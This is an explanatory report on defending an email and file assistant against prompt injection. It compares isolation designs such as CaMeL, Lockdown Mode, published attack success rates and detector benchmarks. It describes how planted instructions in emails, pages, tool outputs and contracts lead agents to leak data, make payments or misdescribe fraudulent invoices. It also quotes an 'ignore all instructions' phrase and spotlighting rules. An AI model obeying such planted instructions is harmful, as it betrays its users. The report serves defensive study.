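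CaMeL's guarantees have also drawn criticism. Garby and colleagues found that its tracking can miss some indirect influences and that repeated retries can leak information. CaMeL also has no mathematical proof that its tracking is sound, whereas their own system does. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends the design to several cooperating agents, but the extension has the same gaps in tracking, and untrusted data can still influence which branch of a plan the agents follow.

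Tallam and Miller (2025) object in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that the design assumes the user's request is trustworthy. If an employee pastes a stranger's text into the request, that text goes directly to the planning model. Tallam and Miller also note the performance overhead of running two models. *CaMeLoT* (2026) points out that the security policies govern individual steps and cannot naturally express requirements about a whole run, such as a company's requirement that every external message eventually lead to a notice in the employee's inbox.

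### Simpler designs and a browser that borrows from them

Many applications do not need all of CaMeL's components. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six design patterns based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a consequential action. CaMeL is an example of the pattern they call code-then-execute.

| Pattern | How it works | What remains possible |
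|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | A poor choice of action from the list |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its tool calls before it reads outside content | Tampering with the content of a planned message |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | A false answer about that document |
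| Dual LLM | A planning model directs a second model, which reads untrusted text and has no tools | Tampering with the second model's output |
| Code-then-execute | The planning model writes a complete program before outside content arrives | Tampering with data that the program uses |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Instructions in the material that the model retrieves |

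The action-selector would be too rigid for an office assistant because it could not summarise anything. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues favour plan-then-execute, dual LLM or code-then-execute for email. They expect little loss of usefulness, since an email assistant's sequence of actions should rarely depend on what a stranger wrote, but they did not measure it. If they are right, most of the loss that Garby and colleagues found in CaMeL comes from restricting where data can go, and a fixed plan is a first improvement that sacrifices relatively little usefulness.

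"Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections" recommends combining design patterns and building agents for particular jobs. It considers general-purpose agents unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees as long as they depend on current language models. Red Hat discusses a related design in which unprivileged agents convert untrusted text into a few approved data types, with no free text, before a privileged agent acts on the converted data. The design greatly reduces successful injections in benchmarks, but developers have to tailor it to each application, and the privileged agent may perform worse without the discarded context.

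Chrome's agent uses a looser version of these ideas. Its planning model reads web pages, so a page can influence the plan. A second model, the User Alignment Critic, receives a description of each proposed action but not the page's unfiltered content, and vetoes any action that it judges does not serve the user's goal. Parker says the dual-LLM pattern and CaMeL partly inspired this arrangement. The critic is harder to deceive than the planner because web content does not reach it directly, but it can still misjudge an action.

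Chrome adds fixed limits around the two models. In the full design, the agent may read from one set of task-relevant sites and act on a smaller set. The first release used a single set for both. The agent also needs the user's confirmation before it visits a banking or medical site on a list, or signs in with a saved password. Before making purchases or sending messages, it will "try to pause", which is a weaker guarantee than required confirmation.

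### OpenAI's Lockdown Mode

Customers who cannot redesign a product may still be able to switch off its riskiest functions. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced such a setting on 13 February for the company's enterprise, education and healthcare plans. OpenAI intended it for a small group of users, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and said most people did not need it. On 4 June, OpenAI began extending the setting to personal accounts and to business accounts that customers manage themselves.

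Lockdown Mode aims to block the last step of a data theft, in which information leaves for the attacker. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the current version makes these changes:

- Web browsing uses only stored copies of pages, so results may be old or missing.
- ChatGPT may not show images in ordinary replies or fetch them from the web.
- Deep research and agent mode, which carry out longer tasks, are unavailable.
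- Code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing workspace, cannot access the network.
- ChatGPT cannot download files for analysis, though users can still upload them.

On personal and self-managed business accounts, the mode blocks connected apps' live access to outside services, and any changes the apps would make there, where these conflict with its protections. In workspaces run by an administrator, the administrator chooses which apps and actions remain, because the mode does not automatically disable every app. OpenAI advises against allowing any action whose effects an attacker might be able to see. Letting ChatGPT send external email, for example, would reopen the route that the mode is meant to close.

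The mode does not affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and personal users can turn it off for a single chat. OpenAI says data could still escape through enabled apps, unforeseen combinations of features or new techniques.

Injection remains possible in Lockdown Mode because ChatGPT still processes content that strangers wrote. A stored web page or an uploaded file can contain a planted instruction, and the model may follow it when writing its answer. In terms of Meta's rule, Lockdown Mode still allows untrusted input and access to private data but restricts external communication.

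### Harm without a forbidden action

An attack can succeed even when the assistant takes only permitted actions. For example, hidden text in a message can lead the assistant to describe a fraudulent invoice as routine when an employee asks for a summary. The assistant contacts no outside server and calls no forbidden tool. If the employee then pays the invoice, the company's records show an authorised person making an ordinary payment.

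None of the designs above reliably prevents this. A quarantined model can still write a false summary, and a fixed plan will deliver it. Meta says its rule does not address misinformation in an agent's response, and OpenAI similarly warns about wrong answers in Lockdown Mode. Restricting the output to a fixed format helps when the employee needs only a date or an amount, although the value may still be false. It is little use for a summary, which has to be free text.

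Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend showing users which source passages support an answer, so that the employee can compare the summary with the email. They caution that these references are hard to make robust and that people may ignore them when checking becomes tedious. For payments, a company can add a check that does not depend on the summary, such as comparing the invoice's bank details with those on file for the supplier.

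## Choosing a model by its published resistance to attack

Limits on tools and permissions cannot stop a deceived assistant from describing a fraudulent invoice as routine. A model that is harder to deceive makes fewer such errors and leaves fewer attacks for the other controls to contain. The company behind the office assistant probably can't train its own model, but it can choose one, and the large developers publish test results that can help it decide. Most of these results appear in system cards, the reports on abilities, risks and safety tests that developers release with new models.

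### How training builds resistance

A developer first decides how to rank instructions from different sources, as OpenAI has done in its chain of command. An instruction inside an email or a web page has no authority of its own, and the model should act on it only if the user's request covers it.

The developer then creates practice cases in which the sources conflict. In one, a user might demand information that the system prompt tells the model to keep private. In another, a user might ask for a summary of an email that contains an instruction to forward files. The model attempts each case many times, and a grader, usually another program, scores the attempts. Training then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

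The grader has to reward useful work as well as resistance. An employee may ask the assistant to do whatever a colleague requests in an email, and a model that ignored all instructions in emails would fail at this. Grading errors also affect the results. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) mentions that the company revised its direct-injection tests to remove ambiguity and make the grader harder to trick.

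Training works best when the practice attacks are varied and difficult. OpenAI generates many of them with an automated attacker and uses them to train its production models. The company credits this method with a sixfold drop in GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on its hardest direct-injection benchmark. OpenAI's models have also improved rapidly against known attacks. In a test of attacks planted in the output of search and other tools, GPT-5.1 resisted 42.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 91.0%. On an easier test of connectors, which link ChatGPT to outside services such as mailboxes, the score rose from 64.9% to 100%.

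Training on examples gives the model a strong tendency to resist attacks rather than a fixed rule, and a new attack may differ from all of those examples. Even familiar attacks can still work sometimes. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes a technique that worked more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and still worked up to 10% of the time against Sol.

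A stronger attacker can also expose weaknesses that earlier tests missed. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, trained a new version of its automated attacker for longer and on more varied attacks. Both versions attacked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in the same 40 coding scenarios. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a later model, Claude Fable 5.1, reports that the share of successful attempts rose from 2.68% with the old version to 90.93% with the new one. Anthropic considers the test unrealistically generous to the attacker, which had practised on the test scenarios, and this is a good reason not to expect a 91% success rate in practice. But Opus 5 did not change between the tests, so it already had these weaknesses when the measured rate was below 3%.

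### Six rates for one model

GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, shows how much a published rate depends on the test:

| Test of GPT-5.6 Sol | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Known attacks through connectors | about 0% |
| Known attacks through search and other tools | 9.0% |
| Direct injection by OpenAI's automated attacker | 0.05% of attempts |
| Indirect injection by the same attacker | 3.77% of attempts |
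| Gray Swan's benchmark of indirect injection | 27.0% within 15 attempts |
| Planted instructions on a simulated message board | 52% |

The 0.05% covers users who try to override the system prompt in a chat, so it is useful to a company that runs a public chatbot. The office assistant's main danger is a stranger's email, for which the 3.77% is more relevant and about 75 times as high. A buyer who saw only the lower figure might wrongly think that the problem was nearly solved. One likely reason for the gap is that an agent has to use the content it reads, so it must work out which parts of an email are information and which are an attempt to redirect it.

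OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists the message board result under alignment instead of prompt injection, so it is easy to overlook. The testers gave the model a browsing task and a local copy of a message board full of instructions to act improperly, for example by disclosing private information. This matches the usual definition of indirect injection. OpenAI repeatedly revised the test to provoke bad behaviour, so the 52% figure does not estimate normal performance. GPT-6 Astra, Sol's successor, also visited the board in 27% of runs but followed none of its improper instructions.

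Luna, the cheapest model in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, failed less often than Sol against the automated attacker's indirect injections (2.94% of the time, compared with 3.77%). But it did slightly worse than Sol in the test of known attacks through search and other tools. A company therefore can't assume that the most expensive model is the most resistant, or rely on one test to compare models.

### Attempts, attackers and safeguards

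Anthropic breaks down its results for Fable 5.1, which it released in September 2026, in more detail. Its tests cover coding, computer use (operating a screen as a person would) and web browsing:

| Test of Fable 5.1 | Attempts per scenario | Without added safeguards | With added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 200 | 9.26% of attempts; 31 of 40 scenarios | 2.05%; 18 of 40 |
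| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87%; 38 of 40 | 12.80%; 36 of 40 |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.07%; 2 of 14 | 0.07%; 2 of 14 |
| Browsing | 10 | 2.64%; 10 of 110 | 0%; 0 of 110 |

**Attempts and scenarios.** Each cell gives the share of attempts that succeeded, followed by the number of scenarios in which at least one did. With safeguards on, the stronger coding attacker succeeded in one of every eight attempts, but at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios. The share of attempts is the better guide when an attacker gets only one chance, and the number of scenarios is better when the attacker can keep trying.

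**Static and adaptive attacks.** The browsing test used attacks from earlier work against a different model, Claude Opus 4.7. Nobody revised them to get past Fable 5.1's safeguards, so the 0% is a result for static attacks. With 1,100 attempts, a true success rate of up to about 0.3% could also have produced no successes. The coding and computer-use attackers were closer to adaptive because they had trained on the test scenarios, but they had trained against earlier Claude models, and Gray Swan ran them unchanged against Fable 5.1.

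The added safeguards in the coding and computer-use tests were probes, which inspect what a tool returns and flag text that looks like a planted instruction. In the browsing test, the added safeguard was the automated check that Claude Code's auto mode runs on actions. Probes made a large difference in coding but none in computer use, where few attacks succeeded even without them.

Probes can also change which model looks best. Without probes, the stronger coding attacker succeeded in 19.47% of attempts against Claude Sonnet 5 and 56.87% against Fable 5.1. With probes, Fable 5.1 was slightly more resistant, at 12.80% against 15.76% for Sonnet 5. Anthropic runs probes in many of its own products, but a company that builds its own application has to find out whether it will get the same protection. It should compare models in the configuration it will use.

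An older model answers requests sent to Fable 5.1 when a classifier detects risky cybersecurity or biology content. In the coding test with the earlier attacker, Claude Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the requests that received a valid response, and attacks succeeded in 9.77% of the requests it handled. No attacks succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The reported overall success rate of 9.26% therefore mostly measures Opus 4.8.

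This does not prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the other attacks, because the classifier did not divide the requests at random, and those it let through may have contained milder attacks. The combined rate is more relevant to a customer than either separate rate, provided that the customer's work triggers the switch about as often. An office assistant would probably trigger it less often than a coding agent. On Gray Swan's benchmark, about half of the coding runs switched models, compared with under 10% of the runs that used other tools.

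Extended thinking, in which a model reasons at length before it acts, can make the model much more resistant to attack. In computer use, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 0.18% of attempts with thinking on and 3.57% with it off. A company that turned thinking off to save time or money could lose much of that resistance. Testers at Gray Swan discovered that some earlier runs labelled "without thinking" had used it, so Anthropic corrected the results in the September card.

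### The Gray Swan benchmark

The closest thing to a common test is Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, which the company created with model developers and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Gray Swan holds public competitions in which people try to plant instructions that deceive leading models. It removes duplicate entries, selects attacks that worked against several models, and replays them against new models.

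The version in the Fable 5.1 card has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, up from 28 scenarios and 1,134 attacks in Anthropic's previous report. The scenarios cover coding, computer use and other tools. The attacker always tries to cause an irreversible harmful action, such as leaking private data, destroying files, compromising a system or making an unintended payment.

Attacks on Fable 5.1 had an estimated success rate of 0.1% in one attempt and 1.0% within 15. The corresponding rates were 0.4% and 4.8% for Opus 5, and 0.6% and 6.5% for the earlier Claude Fable 5. In Anthropic's comparison, the most resistant model from another developer was Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, at 9.2% within 15 attempts. Most of the other developers' remaining models were between 24% and 53%. OpenAI reports 8.5% within 15 attempts for GPT-6 Astra, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

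Fable 5.1's rates are based on only five successful attacks in 7,124 runs, so a few more or fewer would have changed them noticeably, though not enough to bring them near 24%. Most of the successes were in computer use, where the rate within 15 attempts was 4.1%, compared with 0.3% in coding and 0.0% with other tools.

Gray Swan's automated attackers had the opposite result, succeeding often in coding and almost never in computer use. Which surface is weaker therefore depends on which attacks the testers tried. The benchmark's attacks are also static, so it is a good test of whether a model resists attacks that skilled people have already found, but a poor guide to how it would fare against someone devising attacks against that model today.

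### What repeated attempts reveal

The earlier formula, which turned a 5% success rate into 64% over 20 attempts, assumes that every attempt is independent and has the same chance of success. Published results rarely fit it.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, is a useful historical example because its card gave attack success rates for different numbers of attempts. According to VentureBeat, a single attack on the model in computer use succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. The formula therefore predicts an 86% chance of success within ten attempts (1 − 0.822¹⁰) and near certainty within 200. The reported rate for 200 attempts was 78.6%, lower than the formula predicts for ten. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

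Differences between scenarios can explain this. Suppose a test has two scenarios, one in which attacks succeed 10% of the time and another in which they never succeed. The average success rate for a single attempt is 5%. After 20 attempts, the attacker has an 88% chance of having succeeded at least once in the weak scenario and still no chance in the other. The average is therefore 44%, rather than the 64% it would be if each attempt had a 5% chance in both scenarios. More attempts bring the average closer to 50% but never above it. When a rate levels off in this way, attacks nearly always fail in some scenarios and succeed quickly in others.

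Opus 5's coding results against the earlier attacker follow the same pattern. The attacker succeeded in 2.68% of 8,000 attempts, or about 214 times. Thirteen of the 40 scenarios withstood all 200 attempts made on each, so the average success rate in the other 27 must have been about 4%. If all 40 had been equally weak, 200 attempts on each would have broken almost all of them.

The average attack success rate is a poor guide to any particular application, which may resemble one of the weak scenarios or one of the strong ones. If it resembles a weak one, a modest success rate for single attempts gives little protection against an attacker who can keep sending emails.

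Gray Swan's stronger attacker later broke all 40 scenarios, including the 13 resistant ones, so surviving the earlier attempts did not show that a scenario was safe. Attempts by one attacker tend to resemble each other, and a scenario may survive 200 of them because they all have the same shortcomings.

### Comparing developers

Results from the developers' own tests can't be used to rank models against each other. Attacks on GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 0.21% of attempts in OpenAI's test of indirect injection, while attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 9.26% in the coding test with the earlier attacker. The second rate is 44 times the first, but the two tests used different attackers, tasks and rules. On Gray Swan's benchmark, Fable 5.1 had the lower rate, 1.0% within 15 attempts against Astra's 8.5%.

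OpenAI also trains its models against the same family of automated attacker that it uses to evaluate them, so Astra may have become especially good at resisting that attacker. From Sol to Astra, the failure rate fell by a factor of about 18 in OpenAI's test, but by a factor of about three on Gray Swan's benchmark, which draws on attacks by outsiders. Gray Swan's benchmark measures failures within 15 attempts, a rate that generally changes less than a rate per attempt, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The improvement is real, but Gray Swan's benchmark is the better guide to its size.

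Even the shared benchmark does not treat every model alike:

- Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their defences against injection, but with Anthropic's standard classifiers. It tested a version of Astra with safeguards on. Anthropic understands that other developers' models ran through their public services, which may or may not include extra protection.
- OpenAI reports results for 1,810 attacks and Anthropic for 1,804, so the two sets are slightly different.
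- Models that were targets in the competitions tend to score worse, because contestants tailored attacks to them. Anthropic therefore leaves such models out of its comparison.
- The Chinese model Qwen 3.8 skipped computer use, the surface on which Fable 5.1 had most of its failures.

Such details are unlikely to explain a difference as large as that between 1% and 27%, so a company could reasonably use it to narrow its options. The difference between Astra's 8.5% and Gemini 3.7 Flash's 9.2% is too small to matter. Developers also decide which results go into their own cards, even when an outside firm runs the test.

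These comparisons go out of date quickly. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5, had the best result yet on Gray Swan's benchmark. By September, both Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 had done better than Fable 5. On 9 November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a faster, cheaper successor to Fable 5.1. A customer might switch for the speed and price alone, but the September rates were measured on Fable 5.1. Any change of model, even a minor version update, calls for a new look at the evidence.

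### From a test result to the office assistant

Suppose the company is considering a model on which single attack attempts succeed 0.1% of the time. The office assistant's chance of a breach also depends on how many attacks arrive, which nobody has measured well for corporate email, and on what the assistant's permissions allow, so the 0.1% figure can't be read as that chance. TechRepublic likewise points out that OpenAI's figures measure successful attempts in test environments, not the chance of a breach.

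Anthropic argues that its adaptive tests are harsher than reality because real attackers usually don't know the details of the application, and because repeated attempts make them more likely to be noticed. Both points apply to an attacker who concentrates on one company. But Anthropic also observes that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. At a success rate of 0.1%, that would produce one success on average. Because the copies are identical, most mass emails would probably deceive no assistant, and an occasional one would deceive many.

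In other respects, the tests may be too lenient. Gray Swan's scenarios involve harmful actions, so an assistant that only told an employee that a fraudulent invoice was routine would not count as a failure. The tests also use the testers' own system prompts, tools and documents. The same model may do worse at a company that gives it vague instructions or a tool that returns long, messy text.

Realistic tasks can reveal failures that other tests miss. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* benchmark tests models on long business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. PromptArmor describes it as the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon, a recent Google model. The company sells AI security services and benefits when models look vulnerable, but even one successful attack is enough to show that a model with a perfect score on other benchmarks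 is not immune.

The office assistant reads email and files through tools other than coding and computer use, so the published figure for those tools is the most relevant. Fable 5.1's attack success rate on that part of Gray Swan's benchmark was 0.0%, which is encouraging and is a reason to connect the assistant to the mail server through a tool rather than let it operate a mail program on screen. But the figure comes from static attacks. The adaptive tests in the same card cover only coding and computer use, and in coding the success rate rose from low to high when the attacker was stronger.

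The company therefore has good reason to prefer a model that does well on the shared benchmark, but a good score is little reason to relax the assistant's permissions. If the company let the assistant write to outsiders without approval because attacks succeed only 0.1% of the time, one successful malicious email could again leak a confidential file. Approving each message takes the employee a few seconds, and the approval step works the same way with whichever model the company chooses next year.

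## Filtering what reaches the model

Other software can examine a stranger's email before it reaches the office assistant's model. If that software recognises a planted instruction, it can drop the email or ask a person to look at it, so stopping the attack doesn't depend on the resistance that the developer trained into the model. The software also has to let thousands of ordinary emails through, which is harder than catching the planted instructions.

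### Four ways to treat incoming text

A filter's position limits what it can catch. A filter on the user's message can catch jailbreaks and direct injections. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a filter does not check the documents a chatbot retrieves afterwards. The main danger to the office assistant comes from tool output, so it needs a filter between its tools and its model.

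**Word and pattern lists.** Ordinary code can search incoming text for phrases typical of attacks. The search takes almost no time, and a reviewer can see which phrase caused an alarm, but the search finds only the wordings on its list. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested a set of keyword rules that found 3.5% of the attacks in an ordinary test set, with no false alarms. But the same rules flagged 22.9% of 1,472 harmless prompts about topics such as security and system prompts. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that pattern matching in a more elaborate tool did better, though it levelled off at detecting 35–45% of subtle indirect injections on three benchmarks.

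**Small trained classifiers** learn from labelled examples of attacks and harmless text. The classifier gives each new text a score between 0 and 1, and the application flags anything above a threshold, usually 0.5 by default. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 is a widely tested example. The open-source toolkit LLM Guard runs a classifier called ProtectAI v2. Akinrele and Gowda (2026) tested the toolkit in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*. Microsoft sells Prompt Shields through its Azure cloud service and describes it in *Safeguarding AI against jailbreaks and other prompt attacks* as a fine-tuned model that detects and blocks malicious prompts in real time.

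**A second model as judge.** With suitable instructions, a general-purpose language model can decide whether a text is an attack. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (Le, Goh and Tang, 2026) describes a judge that screens messages to public-service chatbots in Singapore. It isolates the core request, assesses the possible harm, drafts a verdict and criticises the draft. It then gives a final answer with a confidence level, which the software converts into a score. This takes about 1.5 seconds per message with a small Google model, compared with 0.04 seconds for Prompt Guard on a laptop chip. The judge also has to process the hostile text, so the attack may mislead it too.

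**Marking untrusted text.** Marking changes the appearance of outside text so that the model can more easily tell it apart from instructions, but it doesn't block any of the text. Microsoft researchers named the method spotlighting in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024). The application can put special symbols before and after a document, insert a symbol throughout the text, or encode the whole document. The system prompt then explains the marking and tells the model not to obey any instructions in the marked text.

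*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how Google applied spotlighting to email. The application inserts a marker every eight characters into the sender, subject and body, all of which an attacker could control. In Google's experiments, summaries stayed mostly as good as before, and the markers worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of planted instructions. Google therefore expects the method to protect less well against some kinds of text.

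Prompt Shields also offers spotlighting as an option. According to Microsoft's *Content filter prompt shields*, the service converts documents to base-64, an encoding that represents data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The option is off by default and makes prompts longer. Like the labels described earlier, spotlighting makes the model more likely to treat a document as data but doesn't guarantee it.

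Companies tend to add a detector before other defences because it doesn't require changing the model or the agent. *Securing LLM-as-a-Service for Small Businesses* (2026) describes a chatbot platform that chose a ready-made detector because it works separately from the language model, needs no retraining and keeps costs low. Unlike narrower permissions, a detector can be running the same day, and employees notice it only when it makes a mistake.

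### One hostile output in a thousand

Suppose that the company's office assistants receive 10,000 tool outputs a day, and assume that ten of them are hostile. The company uses the larger version of Prompt Guard 2. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) set this model's threshold to flag 1% of harmless outputs, and it caught 69.4% of attacks on one benchmark.

The detector would catch about seven of the ten attacks (69.4%), miss the other three, and flag about 100 of the 9,990 harmless outputs (1%). Only about one alarm in 15 would be a real attack.

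A lower threshold would catch more attacks and cause more false alarms, and a higher one would do the reverse. Because harmless outputs are so much more common, the false-positive rate has far more influence on the quality of the alarms than the detection rate:

| Detection rate | False-positive rate | Attacks caught per day | False alarms per day | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69.4% | 1% | 7 | 100 | 6.5% |
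| 100% | 1% | 10 | 100 | 9.1% |
| 69.4% | 0.1% | 7 | 10 | 41% |

Detecting every attack would barely help the person who reads the alarms. Cutting false positives to a tenth would help a lot, but the last row is optimistic because a stricter threshold on the same detector would normally miss more attacks.

Shire and Kim made a similar calculation for two classifiers they had trained. Both scored above 0.98 out of 1 on F1, a measure that combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct. At the example's ratio of 999 harmless inputs to every attack, only 7.0% of one classifier's alarms and 3.8% of the other's would be correct.

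False alarms also add up within a task. If the application drops every flagged output, a single false alarm can prevent the assistant from finishing the employee's request. The harmless AgentDojo tasks in Liu's study averaged 3.5 tool outputs each, so a 1% false-positive rate per output would disrupt about 3.5% of tasks.

### Fifteen detectors on the text that agents process

Developers usually report how well a detector performs on collections of prompts and documents, but an agent's detector screens records, lists and confirmations in the formats that tools return. Liu, of the Japan Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, tested whether the usual scores predict how a detector will behave on tool output. The study covered fifteen publicly downloadable detectors, some of which require accepting a licence, and two general-purpose models acting as judges.

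Liu needed tool outputs that were certain to be harmless, and took them from AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated agent tasks on which Garby and colleagues tested CaMeL. AgentDojo supplies the correct sequence of tool calls for each task. Liu ran these calls without a language model and recorded 339 outputs from 97 tasks involving office work, travel, banking and workplace chat. To obtain hostile outputs, Liu put AgentDojo's own attacks into the simulated data, repeated the calls and labelled an output as injected if it differed from the clean version. Searching the outputs for the attack text had failed because AgentDojo reformats the text when it produces an output.

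The same method gave 1,533 harmless outputs from τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline. τ-bench has no attacks, so Liu took instructions from another benchmark, InjecAgent, and added them to product names, which an outside seller might control. For comparison, Liu used BIPIA, which is often cited for detectors and inserts instructions into emails, tables and answers to programming questions.

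The table gives results for seven of the detectors. It shows false alarms on AgentDojo at each detector's default threshold, and detection rates on each benchmark at a threshold that flags 1% of that benchmark's harmless text.

| Detector | Harmless outputs flagged | Harmless tasks stopped | Attacks caught: AgentDojo | Attacks caught: τ-bench | Attacks caught: BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
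| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 28.9% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

A company that chose its detector by results on the BIPIA benchmark would pick PIGuard, which caught 95.1% of the attacks there but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo. PIGuard's default settings catch more, but they would also block six in ten harmless tasks. In one banking task, PIGuard classified a two-word confirmation of a password change as an attack with complete confidence.

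ProtectAI v2, the classifier in LLM Guard, would stop 69.1% of harmless tasks. When its threshold was made strict enough to limit false positives to 1%, it caught almost no attacks. The high false positive rate did not appear on ordinary prose, where it flagged only 1.2% of business emails and 0.5% of web pages.

Liu used Kendall's τ to measure how well one benchmark's ranking of detectors predicts another's. A τ of 1 means the rankings agree completely, and a τ near 0 means they are unrelated. For detection rates, τ was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo and 0.28 between the two agent benchmarks. For false-positive rates, τ between the agent benchmarks was 0.67. A detector that raises too many false alarms on one agent's outputs will therefore probably do so on another's, but its detection rate has to be measured again.

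The two judges also received the user's request, so they could check whether a tool output contained a request the user had not made. They caught 54–78% of attacks on the agent benchmarks, fewer than Horizon-Labs and Wolf Defender, and 8–15% on BIPIA. Liu used small models and a single set of instructions, so a stronger judge might do better.

The perfect scores call for some caution because a detector that raised no false alarms in 339 outputs could still have a true false-alarm rate of up to about 0.9%, which would mean 90 false alarms a day in the earlier example. Liu also set each 1% threshold using the same harmless outputs later used to score the detector, an advantage no company would have in practice. All the attacks were static, and adaptive attackers would lower the detection rates further.

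### What the detectors learned from

Liu's explanation is that a detector works on text whose form resembles its training examples. The best evidence comes from PIGuard, whose developers published their training data. That data includes 1,116 BIPIA inputs, which are full emails, tables and programming answers, with and without attacks. PIGuard's 95.1% rate is for BIPIA attacks that were not in the training data, but they came from the same source as those inputs and appeared in the same kinds of document. The rate was only slightly higher, 97.9%, when Liu also included BIPIA's other attacks, many of which were in the training data.

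PIGuard's training data also contains 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attacks, as short prompts instead of parts of tool outputs. When the attacks appeared in τ-bench's outputs, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs with an attack from its training data and 55.8% of those with one of the other nine. If PIGuard had learned to recognise the attacks themselves, it should have caught the first group more often.

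By contrast, Liu found no attacks from any of the benchmarks in five public sources of Horizon-Labs's training data, yet Horizon-Labs led on both AgentDojo and τ-bench. Its developers had trained it on instructions planted in documents and tool responses, the same form of text that agents process.

The explanation is plausible, but Liu could audit the training data of only these two detectors, and the search would have missed paraphrases. Other results fit the explanation less well. Sheltron's developers also trained it on agent inputs, but it caught only 20.1% of the attacks on AgentDojo. Prompt Guard 2's documentation mentions no such training, but it did fairly well on both agent benchmarks. A detector with suitable training data is worth shortlisting, but it still needs to be tested.

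### Contracts, chatbots and talk about security

Contracts are a hard test for any detector because they consist largely of instructions about what people must and must not do. They are also a realistic test, since an office assistant may have to summarise a contract written by the other side of a negotiation. In *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026) tested eleven detectors on 683 commercial contracts from their employer, the contract-review company Ivo AI, and 510 from a public collection.

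Most detectors can process only about 512 tokens at a time, so the team split each contract into chunks and counted the contract as flagged if any chunk was flagged. A typical contract had 13 chunks. If each chunk had a 1% false-positive rate and errors were independent, about 12% of harmless contracts of that length would be flagged (1 − 0.99¹³).

The false-alarm rates measured on whole contracts were often much higher. One detector flagged 92% of the company's clean contracts, and two flagged every contract in the public collection. ProtectAI v2 flagged 61% of the company's contracts, while version 1 flagged 0.6%, so an upgrade can make a detector unsuitable for a particular use. Horizon-Labs, which had hardly any false alarms on tool outputs, flagged 15% of the contracts.

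Heimann and colleagues then inserted nine different instructions to automated reviewers into 60 contracts from each collection. At a 1% false positive rate, Horizon-Labs caught the most, 38.0% in the company's contracts and 31.5% in the public ones. It may have flagged some contracts simply because they had been edited, since its scores also tended to rise when the team inserted harmless text.

The team wrote five search patterns from publicly known attack phrases before scoring any contract. These patterns caught 22.2% of the attacks and flagged at most 0.3% of the clean contracts. No trained detector beat them on both measures.

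Language models acting as judges did far better. Claude Opus 4.8 flagged no clean contract and gave every attacked contract a higher score than its original. The cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 caught most attacks but also flagged a harmless request addressed to AI reviewers in at least 80% of cases. When the team had Haiku check every contract and sent only the ones it flagged to Opus, the pair caught 90.0% of the attacks without a false alarm, at about 15% of the cost of using Opus alone. The judges also caught some misleading statements that contained no instruction, while the classifiers missed almost all of them. These results are promising, but the test was small, and the same team wrote the attacks and the judges' instructions. The team did not measure how long the judges took.

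Other studies from 2026 confirm that results from one kind of text say little about another. Three research groups besides Liu tested both Prompt Guard 2 and ProtectAI v2:

| Test | Threshold | Prompt Guard 2 (larger) | ProtectAI v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (Liu) | 1% false positives | 69.4% | 0.5% |
| BIPIA (Liu) | 1% false positives | 10.4% | 0.7% |
| Public contracts (Heimann and colleagues) | 1% false positives | 23.9% | 2.0% |
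| Singapore chatbots (Le and colleagues) | default | 15.7% | 39.6% |
| PIDS-Bench (Shire and Kim) | default | 36.9% | 85.8% |

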